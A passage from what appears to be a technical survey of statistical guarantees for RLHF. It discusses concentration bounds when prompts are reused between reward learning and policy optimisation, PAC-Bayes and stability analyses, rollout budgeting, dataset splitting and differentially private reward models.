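Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives an error of at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 10,000 prompts and a 5% failure probability, this bound is 0.014.

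But the developer uses the prompts to choose the policy, so the bound has to hold for every policy in the class at once. A union bound does this by adding up the failure probabilities of all the policies, which puts the logarithm of their number under the square root:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}|\hat V_{\hat r}(\pi) - V_{\hat r}(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\log|\Pi| = 50$, or about $5\times10^{21}$ policies, the error is at most 0.052.

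Both bounds treat $\hat r$ as a fixed function. If the reward model was trained on the same prompts, $\hat r$ depends on them, so the scores being averaged are no longer independent and the expectation of their average is no longer $V_{\hat r}(\pi)$.

An extreme example shows how badly the inequality can fail. Every prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with true rewards of 0 and 1. The reward model has memorised its training prompts and gives the correct scores on them, but it reverses the scores on all other prompts. If prompts almost never repeat, the policy that always answers B averages a score of 1 on the training prompts but has an expected score of 0, so the error is always 1. For a reward model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an error above 0.014 at 5% or less.

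### Fresh prompts or a larger union bound

One fix is to optimise the policy on prompts that were not used in reward learning. Conditional on the comparisons, the reward model is then a fixed function and the new prompts are still independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without modification, whichever reward model was learned.

The other repair keeps the same prompts and extends the union bound to every pair of a reward model and a policy. If the reward class is $\mathcal R$, there are $|\mathcal R|\times|\Pi|$ pairs, so the bound becomes

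$$\max_{r'\in\mathcal R,\,\pi\in\Pi}|\hat V_{r'}(\pi) - V_{r'}(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi| + \log|\mathcal R| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound also covers the memorising reward model, if that model is in the class. With enough prompts, the bound rules out a gap of 1, because a finite class cannot contain a memorising function for every possible set of prompts.

The table gives the bound on a single prompt error for 10,000 comparisons, each with its own prompt, with $\log|\mathcal R|$ also set to 50.

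| Prompts for the policy stage | Number | Sum under the root, before dividing by $2n$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparisons' own prompts | 10,000 | 50 + 50 + 3.7 | 0.072 |
| Half of them, kept out of reward learning | 5,000 | 50 + 3.7 | 0.073 |
| Additional fresh prompts | 10,000 | 50 + 3.7 | 0.052 |
| Old and fresh prompts pooled | 20,000 | 50 + 50 + 3.7 | 0.051 |

Splitting the data evenly gives a slightly worse bound than reusing all of it. The split removes the reward class from the bound but halves the number of prompts, and with these class sizes the two effects nearly cancel.

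For a general break-even condition, suppose the policy stage gets $m$ of the $n$ prompts to itself. Its bound is smaller than the one for full reuse when

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{\log|\Pi| + \log(2/\delta)}{\log|\Pi| + \log|\mathcal R| + \log(2/\delta)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.518, so the policy stage would need 5,178 of the 10,000 prompts. For an even split, the condition reduces to $\log|\mathcal R| > \log|\Pi| + \log(2/\delta)$, which means the reward class has to be more than $2/\delta$ times as large as the policy class. If $\log|\mathcal R|$ were 200, full reuse would give 0.113 and the even split would still give 0.073.

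The additional prompts are the better option in either case, because they need no labels and don't affect reward learning. But they must come from the distribution of prompts the policy will face, or the average converges to the wrong value.

For a language model, these bounds are as numerically useless as the likelihood lemma, because the log-size of the policy class also runs to billions. They are still useful as a way to account for which choices the developer made with the prompts and how many alternatives each choice had.

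### Why splitting seldom changes the total

The comparison so far includes only the prompt error. Splitting the comparison data evenly to supply prompts for the policy stage also leaves the reward model with half as many labels, and its error already depends on the size of the reward class.

With full reuse, the square root in the joint bound is at most the sum of a part for the policy class and a part for the reward class:

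$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|+\log|\mathcal R|}{2n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{2n}}.$$

Reward learning contributes an error of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$ regardless of the prompts used in the policy stage. The last term is of the same order, so removing it leaves the order of the total error unchanged.

The constants are no kinder to an even split. Write the reward error as $c\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$. Halving the labels raises it by $0.41\,c\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$, while the most that independent prompts can save is $0.71\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$. So an even split loses whenever $c$ is above 1.7. For rewards between 0 and 1, the flatness of the Bradley-Terry curve alone contributes a factor of about 5 to $c$, and imperfect coverage increases it further. In the example with log-sizes of 50, taking $c=5$ puts the reward error at about 0.35 with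 all the labels and 0.50 with half, against a change of 0.001 in the prompt error. (A lopsided split that gives the policy stage only a few prompts can come out ahead if the reward class is much the larger one, but again only by a constant factor.)

The faster rate that Zhao and colleagues prove for a planning oracle could be an exception. There the reward error contributes a term that shrinks as $1/n$, so the $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/n}$ term from the joint bound would dominate it. Independent prompts would remove the dominating term, but a term for the policy class would remain.

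It turns out that the joint bound isn't even necessary. The decomposition above measured the prompt error under the learned reward, which is what caused the dependence. The developer can just as well measure it under the true reward:

$$V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat\pi) \le \big[V_r(\pi^*)-\hat V_r(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V_r(\hat\pi)-V_r(\hat\pi)\big] + \hat V_{r-\hat r}(\pi^*) + \hat V_{\hat r - r}(\hat\pi).$$

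Hoeffding's inequality applies even though nobody observes $r$, because $r$ doesn't depend on which prompts the developer drew. The union bound has to cover only the policies, so each prompt error is at most 0.052 with full reuse. Getting the same bound otherwise required 10,000 fresh prompts.

The last two terms are the reward model's errors on the prompts it trained on, and the likelihood controls these directly. A lemma in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) bounds the sum of squared errors in predicted reward differences over the training comparisons by a constant times $\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)$, where $N_{\mathcal R}$ measures the size of the reward class. Dividing by the number of comparisons, $n$, gives a mean squared error of order $\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)/n$, the same order as on new prompts.

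The lemma covers only the responses that appear in the comparisons, but a policy may generate others. The likelihood argument also works when the prompts are held fixed and the responses are redrawn from the reference policy, and a coverage coefficient then extends the argument to the learned policy. As in the earlier bounds, the reward class must contain the true reward.

The memorising reward model is perfectly accurate on its training prompts, so a developer who reuses them correctly picks the policy that always answers B. With fresh prompts, the average score would be close to the expected score, by Hoeffding's inequality, but the developer would pick the worse policy, which always answers A. Reusing the prompts therefore leads to the better policy, even though the resulting score is a very poor estimate of the expected score. Real reward models are less extreme, but they do tend to be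 more accurate near their training data.

### Rollouts and the PAC-Bayes bound

A real policy stage estimates the expectation over responses too, by sampling. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, keep the two sampling errors apart. They draw $n$ prompts and $K$ rollouts for each, and they put the KL penalty back in. The penalty uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for each rollout. This log-ratio can be enormous for a rare response, so they clip it to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Each rollout's score minus its penalty then stays within an interval of length $1+2\beta\tau$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies twice. For a fixed policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

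$$\text{sampling error} \le (1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The 1 in the second bracket comes from the prompts, and extra rollouts don't reduce it. The $1/\sqrt K$ comes from the rollouts, and that part of the error depends only on their total number, $nK$. With $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and 10,000 prompts, the two parts add up to 0.059 for one rollout per prompt and 0.044 for four. Unlimited rollouts would still leave 0.030, because they only make the estimate on the same prompts more precise.

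Clipping changes the objective, which adds an error that more data doesn't remove. Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that balances this error against the sampling error. With 10,000 prompts and one rollout each, that threshold clips about 6% of the log-ratios, and the share falls as the sample grows.

To cover a policy chosen with the prompts, Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound in place of a union bound. The developer fixes a prior $P$, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing the prompts and rollouts. Afterwards the developer may choose any other distribution $Q$ over policies, and the bound holds for all of them at once. Its sampling part is

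$$(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This KL divergence compares distributions over whole policies, unlike the penalty in the training objective, which compares distributions over responses. It measures how much the developer learned from the prompts in choosing the policy. If the prior is uniform over $M$ candidates and the developer picks a single one, the divergence is $\log M$, and the PAC-Bayes bound is nearly the same as the union bound. With $\log M = 50$ and no KL penalty, the prompt part of the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.0525, compared with 0.0518 for the union bound.

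PAC-Bayes does better when the chosen policies stay close to the prior, because the complexity penalty can then be small even in an infinite class. Tang and colleagues work out a case in which the prior $P$ is a normal distribution over the network's parameters and the late steps of stochastic gradient descent scatter around an optimum. The penalty includes the squared distance from the prior's centre to that optimum, scaled by the prior's spread, so centring the prior on the reference policy's parameters would favour small updates. But the penalty also includes terms summed over all the parameters, so it may still be very large for a language model.

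The rollout part of the bound is probably looser than necessary. If the developer draws new rollouts after training ends, they are independent of everything that went into choosing the policy, so Hoeffding's inequality suffices for them without a KL term. The prompt part still needs the KL term because the developer reuses the prompts.

### A reward model "given" in advance

Tang and colleagues' bound applies to a reward model chosen without the evaluation prompts, although the theorem explicitly requires only the prior to be independent of the evaluation prompts and rollouts. In the appendix, the two supporting lemmas start from "a given reward function", and the main proof applies them to an arbitrary reward model. This shows that the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for each reward model separately. It doesn't show that the bound holds for all reward models at once with that probability,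 which would be necessary to apply it to a reward model fitted to the same prompts.

So the theorem covers a pipeline that takes its policy-stage prompts from outside the comparison data. The paper's notation fits that reading, since it uses one distribution for the prompts in the preference data and another for evaluation. If a pipeline reuses prompts, the developer can instead put the prior on pairs of reward models and policies. With finite classes and a uniform prior, this adds $\log|\mathcal R|$ to the KL term. In the example, the prompt part rises from 0.052 to 0.072, as it did with the union bound.

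Independent prompts also allow a better prior. The prior may depend on anything the developer knew before drawing the prompts, which in this case includes the reward model. The developer could therefore centre the prior on a policy already trained against that reward model with other prompts, so that the penalty in the bound reflects only the adjustments made since. With reused prompts, such a prior would violate the theorem's one explicit independence condition.

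Tang and colleagues raise the dependence problem for another quantity, the clipping threshold. They suggest setting it from the log-ratios in the evaluation batch, but call this a heuristic unless the developer adds a uniform bound or splits the sample. The same caution applies to a reward model learned from the batch's prompts.

The full bound includes the reward model's root mean squared error on the comparison data's distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. Tang and colleagues take that error as given and don't derive it from the number of labels. They separate the coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for responses, and the prompt part measures how much the bound can grow when fresh prompts come from a different source. Suppose half of users' prompts concern programming but only a tenth of the labelled ones do. The prompt part is then $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.1 + 0.5^2/0.9}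 \approx 1.67$, so the bound on the reward error grows by up to two thirds.

### More prompts or more rollouts

Separating the sampling errors also helps decide how to divide a computing budget between prompts and rollouts. Suppose every rollout takes the same amount of compute and the budget allows 10,000. Without the KL penalty, Tang and colleagues' bound is 0.030 for 10,000 prompts with one rollout each, and 0.044 for 2,500 prompts with four each. The total number of rollouts is the same in both cases, so the rollout part of the bound doesn't change and only the number of prompts matters. One rollout per prompt is always best when every rollout takes the same compute.

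In practice, a new prompt costs more than another rollout on an old one. The model has to process the prompt's text before it generates anything, and further rollouts can reuse that work. If processing a prompt costs $c_{\text{prefill}}$ and generating a rollout costs $c_{\text{decode}}$, the bound is smallest at

$$K^* = \max\left\{1, \left(\frac{c_{\text{prefill}}}{c_{\text{decode}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

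Four rollouts per prompt are justified when processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a rollout, as it might for a long document with a one-line summary. One rollout is still the right number when the two take equal compute.

These rules come from a worst-case bound in which prompts and rollouts vary equally. Tang and colleagues also give a version that uses the variances themselves. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ be the variance of the policy's expected score from one prompt to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}$ the average variance among rollouts on the same prompt. The best number of rollouts is then about

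$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prefill}}}{c_{\text{decode}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}}\right\}.$$

If the variance between rollouts on one prompt is nine times the variance between prompts, a developer should draw three rollouts per prompt, even when a new prompt costs the same as another rollout. This rule is the more useful one because both variances are easy to estimate from a pilot run with a few rollouts per prompt.

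All three rules minimise the error in a policy's measured score. Some training algorithms need more than one rollout per prompt regardless of this error, because they compare rollouts on the same prompt to decide which ones to reinforce.

Training in the summarisation case study mentioned earlier made about 8.56 passes over 116,722 prompts. If we treat the repeats as extra rollouts from one fixed policy and leave out the KL penalty, the prompt part of the bound is 0.004 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A million distinct prompts would reduce it to 0.0015. In this sense, the prompts represent users' requests well enough if they come from the right distribution. However, the bound for a fixed policy doesn't account for how closely training has fitted the policy to those prompts.

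### When the reward model determines the policy

With a planning oracle, the policy was a fixed function of the reward model, so the suboptimality gap included no error from using a finite set of prompts. The same is true of a pipeline that samples sixteen responses from the reference policy for each user prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

The finite number of prompts matters again only if the developer reports the policy's average score on them. There are at most $|\mathcal R|$ pairs of a reward model and its policy, so a uniform bound needs a $\log|\mathcal R|$ term but no term for the policy class. The reported score is within 0.052 of its expectation on the 10,000 prompts that trained the reward model, and within 0.014 on 10,000 fresh prompts, because the reward model and policy were both fixed beforehand. Independent prompts help much more here than in the earlier comparison,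 but they improve only the measurement, not the policy.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a policy stage that does tune on prompts and can still end up at the closed-form solution. Rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ features, with true weights $\theta^*$, and the policies have the closed form for some weights $\theta$. With the KL penalty included and rewards rescaled so that $\beta=1$, the gradient of the average objective on the sampled prompts is

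$$V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where the matrix $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the policy, averaged over the prompts. If this matrix is invertible for all weights under consideration, the gradient is zero only at $\theta=\theta^*$. Tuning on a finite set of prompts then recovers the optimal policy exactly, with no error of order $1/\sqrt n$ left over.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. The average score on the sampled prompts differs from its expectation, but the same weights are optimal at every prompt, so changing the prompts changes the score and not the best policy. Sampling prompts causes error in the policy itself when the policy class is too small to contain a policy that is optimal at every prompt, so that doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others.

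Li and colleagues call their framework end-to-end, but they assume that the true rewards are available, so it includes no labels or learned reward model. A developer therefore can't use the theorem as it stands to decide whether reward learning and policy optimisation may share prompts.

The result extends to a learned reward, at least in this linear setting. Replacing $\theta^*$ with the reward model's weights $\hat\theta$ changes the gradient to $V_S(\theta)(\hat\theta-\theta)$. The matrix $V_S(\theta)$ depends on the prompts, the features and the policy's weights, but not on the reward. If it is invertible throughout the region, tuning leads to $\hat\theta$ for every reward model in that region, including one fitted to the same prompts. Reusing the prompts then adds nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from errors in the reward model.

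The theorem requires a very large number of prompts, which grows with $d$ and with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the features' expected variance in every direction. For ten features in vectors of length at most 1, $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.1. Even in that best case, with true weights of length at most 1 and a 5% failure probability, the condition requires about 1.5 million prompts. Invertibility surely holds with far fewer prompts in most problems.

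### Stability without full coverage

Often the prompts don't exercise every feature, and $V_S$ isn't invertible. Li and colleagues then use algorithmic stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one prompt in its training set changes the learned policy's objective by at most a small amount at every prompt. A stable algorithm can't have fitted itself closely to individual prompts, so its average objective on them stays near the expected one. Their bound on the difference is of order

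$$\mathcal E_{\text{stab}}\,\log n\,\log(1/\rho) + \sqrt{\log(1/\rho)/n},$$

where $\mathcal E_{\text{stab}}$ is the largest such change and $\rho$ the failure probability. This needs no count of the policies in the class. With 10,000 prompts and a 5% failure probability, the logarithms multiply the stability term by about 28.

The proof assumes that the feature vector of any prompt and response lies almost entirely within the directions that the training prompts cover, and that the remainder shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Under this assumption, two policies that both have small gradients on the training prompts also have similar objectives on new prompts. Replacing one training prompt barely changes the gradient, so the stability term is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The suboptimality gap has the same order, up to logarithms.

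Li and colleagues describe the rate as independent of the dimension, but the constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalues of $V_S$, which may well shrink as features are added. The result also depends heavily on the coverage assumption, which must hold for prompts the developer hasn't seen yet. A new kind of request that uses an unfamiliar feature violates it.

The result extends to gradient ascent, where the gap is of order $T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps, and to stochastic gradient ascent, where $T^{-1/8}$ replaces $T^{-1/4}$. Matching the $1/\sqrt n$ rate takes $n^2$ steps for gradient ascent and $n^4$ for the stochastic version. With 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ and $10^{16}$ steps, so the guarantee for stochastic ascent is out of practical reach. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the gap depends on $n$ as predicted and falls with more steps, but the experiments involve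 no language model.

A stability analysis could in principle handle data reuse directly. It would replace one whole comparison, including its prompt, responses and label, and track how far both the reward model and the policy move. If reward learning is stable and the policy changes smoothly with the reward model, the combined pipeline is also stable, and the proof needs neither independent stages nor a union bound over reward models. Li and colleagues' theorem provides the policy part of this argument for linear rewards. The reward-learning part would have to cover label noise, which their setting removes.

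## Dividing one dataset between the stages

The bounds so far favour reusing the whole dataset, or adding fresh unlabelled prompts where a developer can get them. A developer may still have to divide one labelled dataset, either because a proof requires it or to protect the people whose records are in the dataset. As worked out earlier, an even split then raises the bound on the reward error by a factor of 1.41 or 2, so the split needs to provide the intended independence.

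### Making the split

The dataset should be split by prompt, with all of a prompt's responses and labels kept in the same part. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to one prompt as A, B, C, D, from best to worst, which yields six comparisons. The developer instead assigns each comparison to a stage at random. If A–B, B–C and C–D go to reward learning and the other three go to the policy stage, both parts contain the prompt and all four responses. A reward model that fits its three comparisons must rank the responses A, B, C, D, so it also gets the other three right, even if it has learned nothing that helps with other prompts.

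A prompt with four ranked responses yields six comparisons. If the comparisons are split evenly at random, all six land on the same side with probability $2\times(1/2)^6 = 1/32$, so about 97% of these prompts appear in both stages. With a 90:10 split, 47% do. The reward model then has fewer labels to train on but still depends on the policy stage's prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed reward model doesn't apply.

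Near-duplicates leak in the same way. If two users paste in the same template with different names, a reward model trained on one copy has in effect been partly trained on the other. The developer therefore removes near-duplicates before splitting the data, although this makes popular requests rarer in training than in use. Where that matters, the developer can instead keep the copies and assign each whole cluster of them to one part.

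The developer then assigns prompts at random, in a ratio fixed before anyone looks at results. Trying several ratios and reporting only the best evaluation score would again inflate the reported score. The developer also needs to specify whether the ratio counts prompts or comparisons. In InstructGPT's data, one prompt could have six times as many comparisons as another, so half the prompts may have much more or much less than half the comparisons.

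The developer can make the assignment reproducible by computing it from a hash of each prompt's (or cluster's) identifier. Comparisons collected later for an old prompt then join the right part automatically. The developer also records which stage used which part, including informal uses. For example, if someone reads the policy's failures on the second part and retrains the reward model to fix them, the new reward model is no longer independent of that part.

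### InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm

InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for reward learning and 31,000 for PPO. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user. They also divided training, validation and test data by user, which is stricter than dividing by prompt because one person's requests often resemble each other. This division doesn't by itself separate the data for reward learning from the data for PPO.

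*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing RLHF methods with simulated human feedback, starts from 52,000 instructions with responses. It assigns 10,000 instructions to supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 to pairwise comparisons, 20,000 to methods such as PPO and 2,000 to validation, and reserves 10,000 for future use. Giving the largest part to methods such as PPO uses up no preference labels, because those 20,000 instructions were never labelled.

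Both divisions reflect early practice, from 2022 and 2023. They were design choices rather than experiments on splitting, so the success of either pipeline does not show that separate prompts improved it.

### A proof that uses two parts

People disagree about which answer is better, partly because of who they are. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the reward depend on the labeller as well as the response:

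$$r(u,x,y) = u^\top \Theta\,\phi(x,y).$$

Here $u$ is a vector of $d_u$ characteristics of the labeller, such as age and education, $\phi(x,y)$ is a vector of $d_\phi$ features of the prompt and response, and $\Theta$ is a matrix of unknown weights. In their main simulations $\Theta$ is 20 by 29, so it has 580 weights. They assume that $\Theta$ has low rank $k$, meaning that it is a sum of $k$ terms, each pairing one combination of characteristics with one combination of features.

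Their method uses the first $n_1$ comparisons to fit the whole matrix under the rank constraint. This fit estimates two subspaces, one containing the relevant combinations of characteristics and the other the relevant combinations of features. The developer then rotates the data from the remaining $n_2$ comparisons to line up with these subspaces. With $k=3$, the block of $17\times26=442$ weights that lies outside both subspaces should be close to zero, so the developer drops it and refits the other 138 weights on the rotated data. The developer then builds a confidence set around the refitted weights and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, as in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method.

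The split matters at the refitting step. The error in the refitted weights depends largely on the average of $e_i z_i$, where $e_i$ is the difference between a comparison's label, coded as 0 or 1, and the true probability that it is 1, and $z_i$ is the rotated data for that comparison. If the rotation was computed from other comparisons, it does not depend on these labels, so each product has mean zero and the usual concentration bounds apply. If it was computed from the same comparisons, $z_i$ depends on $e_i$ and the average can be biased.

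Lee and colleagues' bound on the refitted weights has a noise term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_2}$ and a term for the dropped block. That block is a product of two estimation errors, one for each subspace, so its term shrinks as $1/n_1$. If each part is a fixed share of the $n$ comparisons, the suboptimality gap is of order $\sqrt{(d_u+d_\phi)k/n}$, times a coverage coefficient. Without the low-rank assumption, it would be of order $\sqrt{d_u d_\phi/n}$. In the simulated dimensions, the first expression is about half the second, so the low-rank method would still have the smaller gap after an even split multiplied its gap by 1.41.

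Even the proof could probably work without the split. Once the block is removed, the remaining matrix has rank at most $2k$, whatever rotation the developer used. A uniform bound over all matrices of that rank would also hold for a rotation learned from the same labels. The log-size of that class is again of order $(d_u+d_\phi)k$, up to logarithms, so the bound should keep its rate and only its constants should get worse.

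### Why not splitting did better

Lee and colleagues tested the split in a simulation with ten possible responses. Two thirds of the comparisons were between the same two responses, so the data covered the other eight thinly. They used 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 of the comparisons for the subspace step, and also tried using the whole dataset for both steps. (The paper defines this ratio as the total divided by the first part, which can't be below 1, so the fraction is presumably inverted.) The ratio had little effect on performance, and the version without a split did best. They dropped the split in all later experiments, so those experiments test a procedure that their theorem doesn't cover.

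The bound suggests why. The table shows how much each split would increase its two error terms compared with using all the data in both steps, assuming the resulting dependence did no harm.

| Share for the subspace step | Noise in the refitted weights | Error from the dropped block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.12 | × 5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| 0.8 | × 2.24 | × 1.25 |
| No split | × 1 | × 1 |

Every split makes both terms larger, in return for protection against a dependence that was probably weak here. A rank-3 matrix of this size has 138 free parameters, and the main simulations use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, so no single label can rotate the subspaces much. A proof has to rule out the worst dependence that could arise, but the data lost to splitting raise the error in every run.

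The width of the confidence set is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_2}$, so splitting, which reduces $n_2$, widens the set and makes the policy more cautious. With 1,000 comparisons and the paper's preferred setting, the width is 2.7 for an even split and 1.9 without splitting, if $n_2$ counts all the data. Lee and colleagues found separately that too wide a set hurts performance. Some of the advantage of not splitting may therefore come from a better level of caution rather than better estimates.

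Jedra, Réveillard and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Bandits via Tight Two-to-Infinity Singular Subspace Recovery*, got a similar result without preference data. In their problem, a learner sees a context, takes an action and observes its noisy reward directly. The average rewards form a matrix, which was 50 by 50 with rank 2 in the experiment. The first phase estimates the matrix's subspaces, and the second re-estimates the rewards by least squares in 196 dimensions. Over 50 runs, a larger first phase seemed to help when samples were few, but not when they were plentiful. Using every sample in both phases appeared more efficient than any of the splits (again 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5), though they acknowledge that this is "not justified theoretically". They also drop the split in all later experiments in the paper.

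One of those later experiments suggests that reusing the data added little error. Jedra and colleagues plotted the leading term of their error bound as if the subspaces were given and the second phase had all the samples. At reasonably large sample sizes, the unsplit method's error followed that curve closely. However, both experiments measured the error in estimating a fixed policy's value, so they did not optimise a policy against the estimates.

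The results of these simulations may not hold for large language models. In both simulations, the true rewards fit the assumed model, and there are many more observations than free parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had far more parameters than training prompts, so it could fit individual labels, and its errors on reused prompts could depend far more on label noise than in the simulations. The simulated policies also choose from a short list of actions, whereas a language model can write responses unlike any in the comparisons, and PPO has thousands of steps to find those that the reward model overrates.

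Both methods use the second part of the data to re-estimate the rewards, and neither method uses either part to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on real text, with 9,402 training prompts and responses from eight language models, but they represented each response by its scores from ten existing reward models and simulated the preference labels from a low-rank matrix. The experiment therefore again tests the method where its assumptions hold.

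### A separate privacy budget for each stage

Privacy is a reason to split that has nothing to do with overfitting. Prompts may contain medical or financial details, and a trained model can reveal them. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A procedure $M$ has this property with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of outcomes,

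$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Developers usually enforce the budget by limiting the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise to every update.

Using the same records in both stages weakens their differential privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, two stages that each have $\varepsilon=1$ have a combined $\varepsilon=2$, so one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 2.7 (ignoring $\delta$). If the stages use disjoint records, each record is used in only one noisy training run and the total $\varepsilon$ stays at 1.

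Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, build their pipeline on the second rule. They divide the private data into one set with reference answers for supervised fine-tuning, one with comparisons for reward learning, and one with only prompts for PPO. Each stage can use the full privacy budget, and the pipeline as a whole stays within that same budget. This requires each user to contribute to at most one set, so splitting by prompt isn't enough when a user has sent several. They also describe letting users contribute to all three sets and dividing the budget between the stages, but they chose disjoint sets because that was simpler.

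The reward model has to be private even though PPO adds its own noise. Wu and colleagues explain that the privacy analysis of PPO's noisy updates relies on each random batch involving only a few records. If the reward model isn't private, every gradient in PPO depends on the entire comparison dataset, and that analysis fails. Reusing batches within PPO also complicates the privacy accounting, so Wu and colleagues make one pass over each batch, whereas a common implementation makes four by default.

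Their results on a film-review task give a rough idea of how much the noise lowers reward. With an existing sentiment classifier as the reward model, GPT-2 Large reached an average reward of 3.32 without privacy, 3.20 at $\varepsilon=4$ and 0.71 at $\varepsilon=1$. The task has no human comparisons and no reward-learning stage, so these results can't show how much dividing the data hurts performance.

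A bound from Cho and Sun allows a rough comparison of the two options for the reward-learning stage. For linear rewards with $d$ features and noise added only in reward learning, they bound the suboptimality gap, up to logarithms, by

$$\frac{d}{\beta n} + \frac{d}{\beta n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary statistical error and the second is the error added by privacy protection. Giving reward learning half the comparisons doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Giving it all the comparisons and half the privacy budget also quadruples the second term but leaves the first unchanged. By this formula, a developer should divide the budget rather than the data, and tighter composition rules would widen the advantage. Privacy accounting is still easier with disjoint data, since there is no budget to allocate.

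### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun add noise only in reward learning, so that stage gets all the comparisons and the whole budget.

They chose this stage because its gradients are easier to control. They freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear output layer on its features. If every feature vector has length at most $L$, each comparison's gradient has length at most $2L$, and the developer can use that bound to set the noise without truncating gradients. Policy gradients contain the derivative of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which has no upper limit because the probability in its denominator can be arbitrarily small. Private policy training therefore has to truncate large gradients, which biases the updates.

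The method uses the closed-form solution for the policy wherever it can be computed. For language models, it draws several responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest private reward. There is no second training stage, so the prompts in the comparison dataset are not needed again.

An experiment on simulated data compared this reward-only method with a private version of DPO and with a two-stage baseline that trains a private reward model on half the comparisons and a private policy on the other half, each with the full privacy budget. With 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon=1$ and a strong KL penalty ($\beta=2$), the average gaps over 30 trials were 0.024 for the reward-only method, 0.059 for the split baseline and 0.270 for private DPO. The reference policy's own gap was about 0.056, so the split baseline and private DPO both did worse on average than the policy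 they started from.

The advantage over DPO depends on $\beta$ and the number of comparisons. At $\beta=1$ with 1,000 comparisons, the two methods tied, with a gap of about 0.043. At $\beta=0.5$ with 100 comparisons, private DPO did better, with a gap of 0.176 against 0.323, because a light KL penalty amplifies errors in the reward model. At the same $\beta$ with 1,000 comparisons, private DPO did worse, with a gap of 0.093 against 0.070.

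The split baseline both divides the data and adds a second noisy training stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Its policy update is Cho and Sun's simplification of PPO, which works on fixed pairs of responses and samples no rollouts. Still, the labels lost to splitting could alone account for much of its deficit. At $\beta=1$ with 1,000 comparisons, the reward-only method's gap fell from 0.043 at $\varepsilon=1$ to 0.020 at $\varepsilon=2$. If the gap has the form $a+b/\varepsilon^2$, as the bound suggests, then $a\approx0.012$ and $b\approx0.031$. Halving the comparisons doubles $a$ and quadruples $b$, which predicts a gap of 0.055 at $\varepsilon=2$, about the same as the split baseline's gap there. The match is surely partly luck, because two measurements can't test the formula and the second noisy stage should have added something to the gap.

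The experiment on real comparisons is harder to interpret. Cho and Sun took 40,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept 8,000 for testing. Their reference policy was Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. At $\varepsilon=1$, their private reward model gave the preferred response the higher score in 59.4% of test pairs. They measured the two policy-training methods by how often the policy gave the preferred response the higher total probability, which was 52.9% of the time for the split baseline and 51.9% for private DPO.

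These figures compare a reward model with two policies. A response's total probability also tends to fall with its length, so a policy can do badly on this measure and still write good answers. A direct test of the split would compare the private reward model trained on all 32,000 training pairs with the one trained on half of them, but the published comparison leaves out the model trained on half. It also doesn't score the responses that the reward-only method finally returns. Cho and Sun illustrate those responses with a single prompt, a request for an executive's phone number. The method selected an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

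## Using fresh batches in repeated rounds

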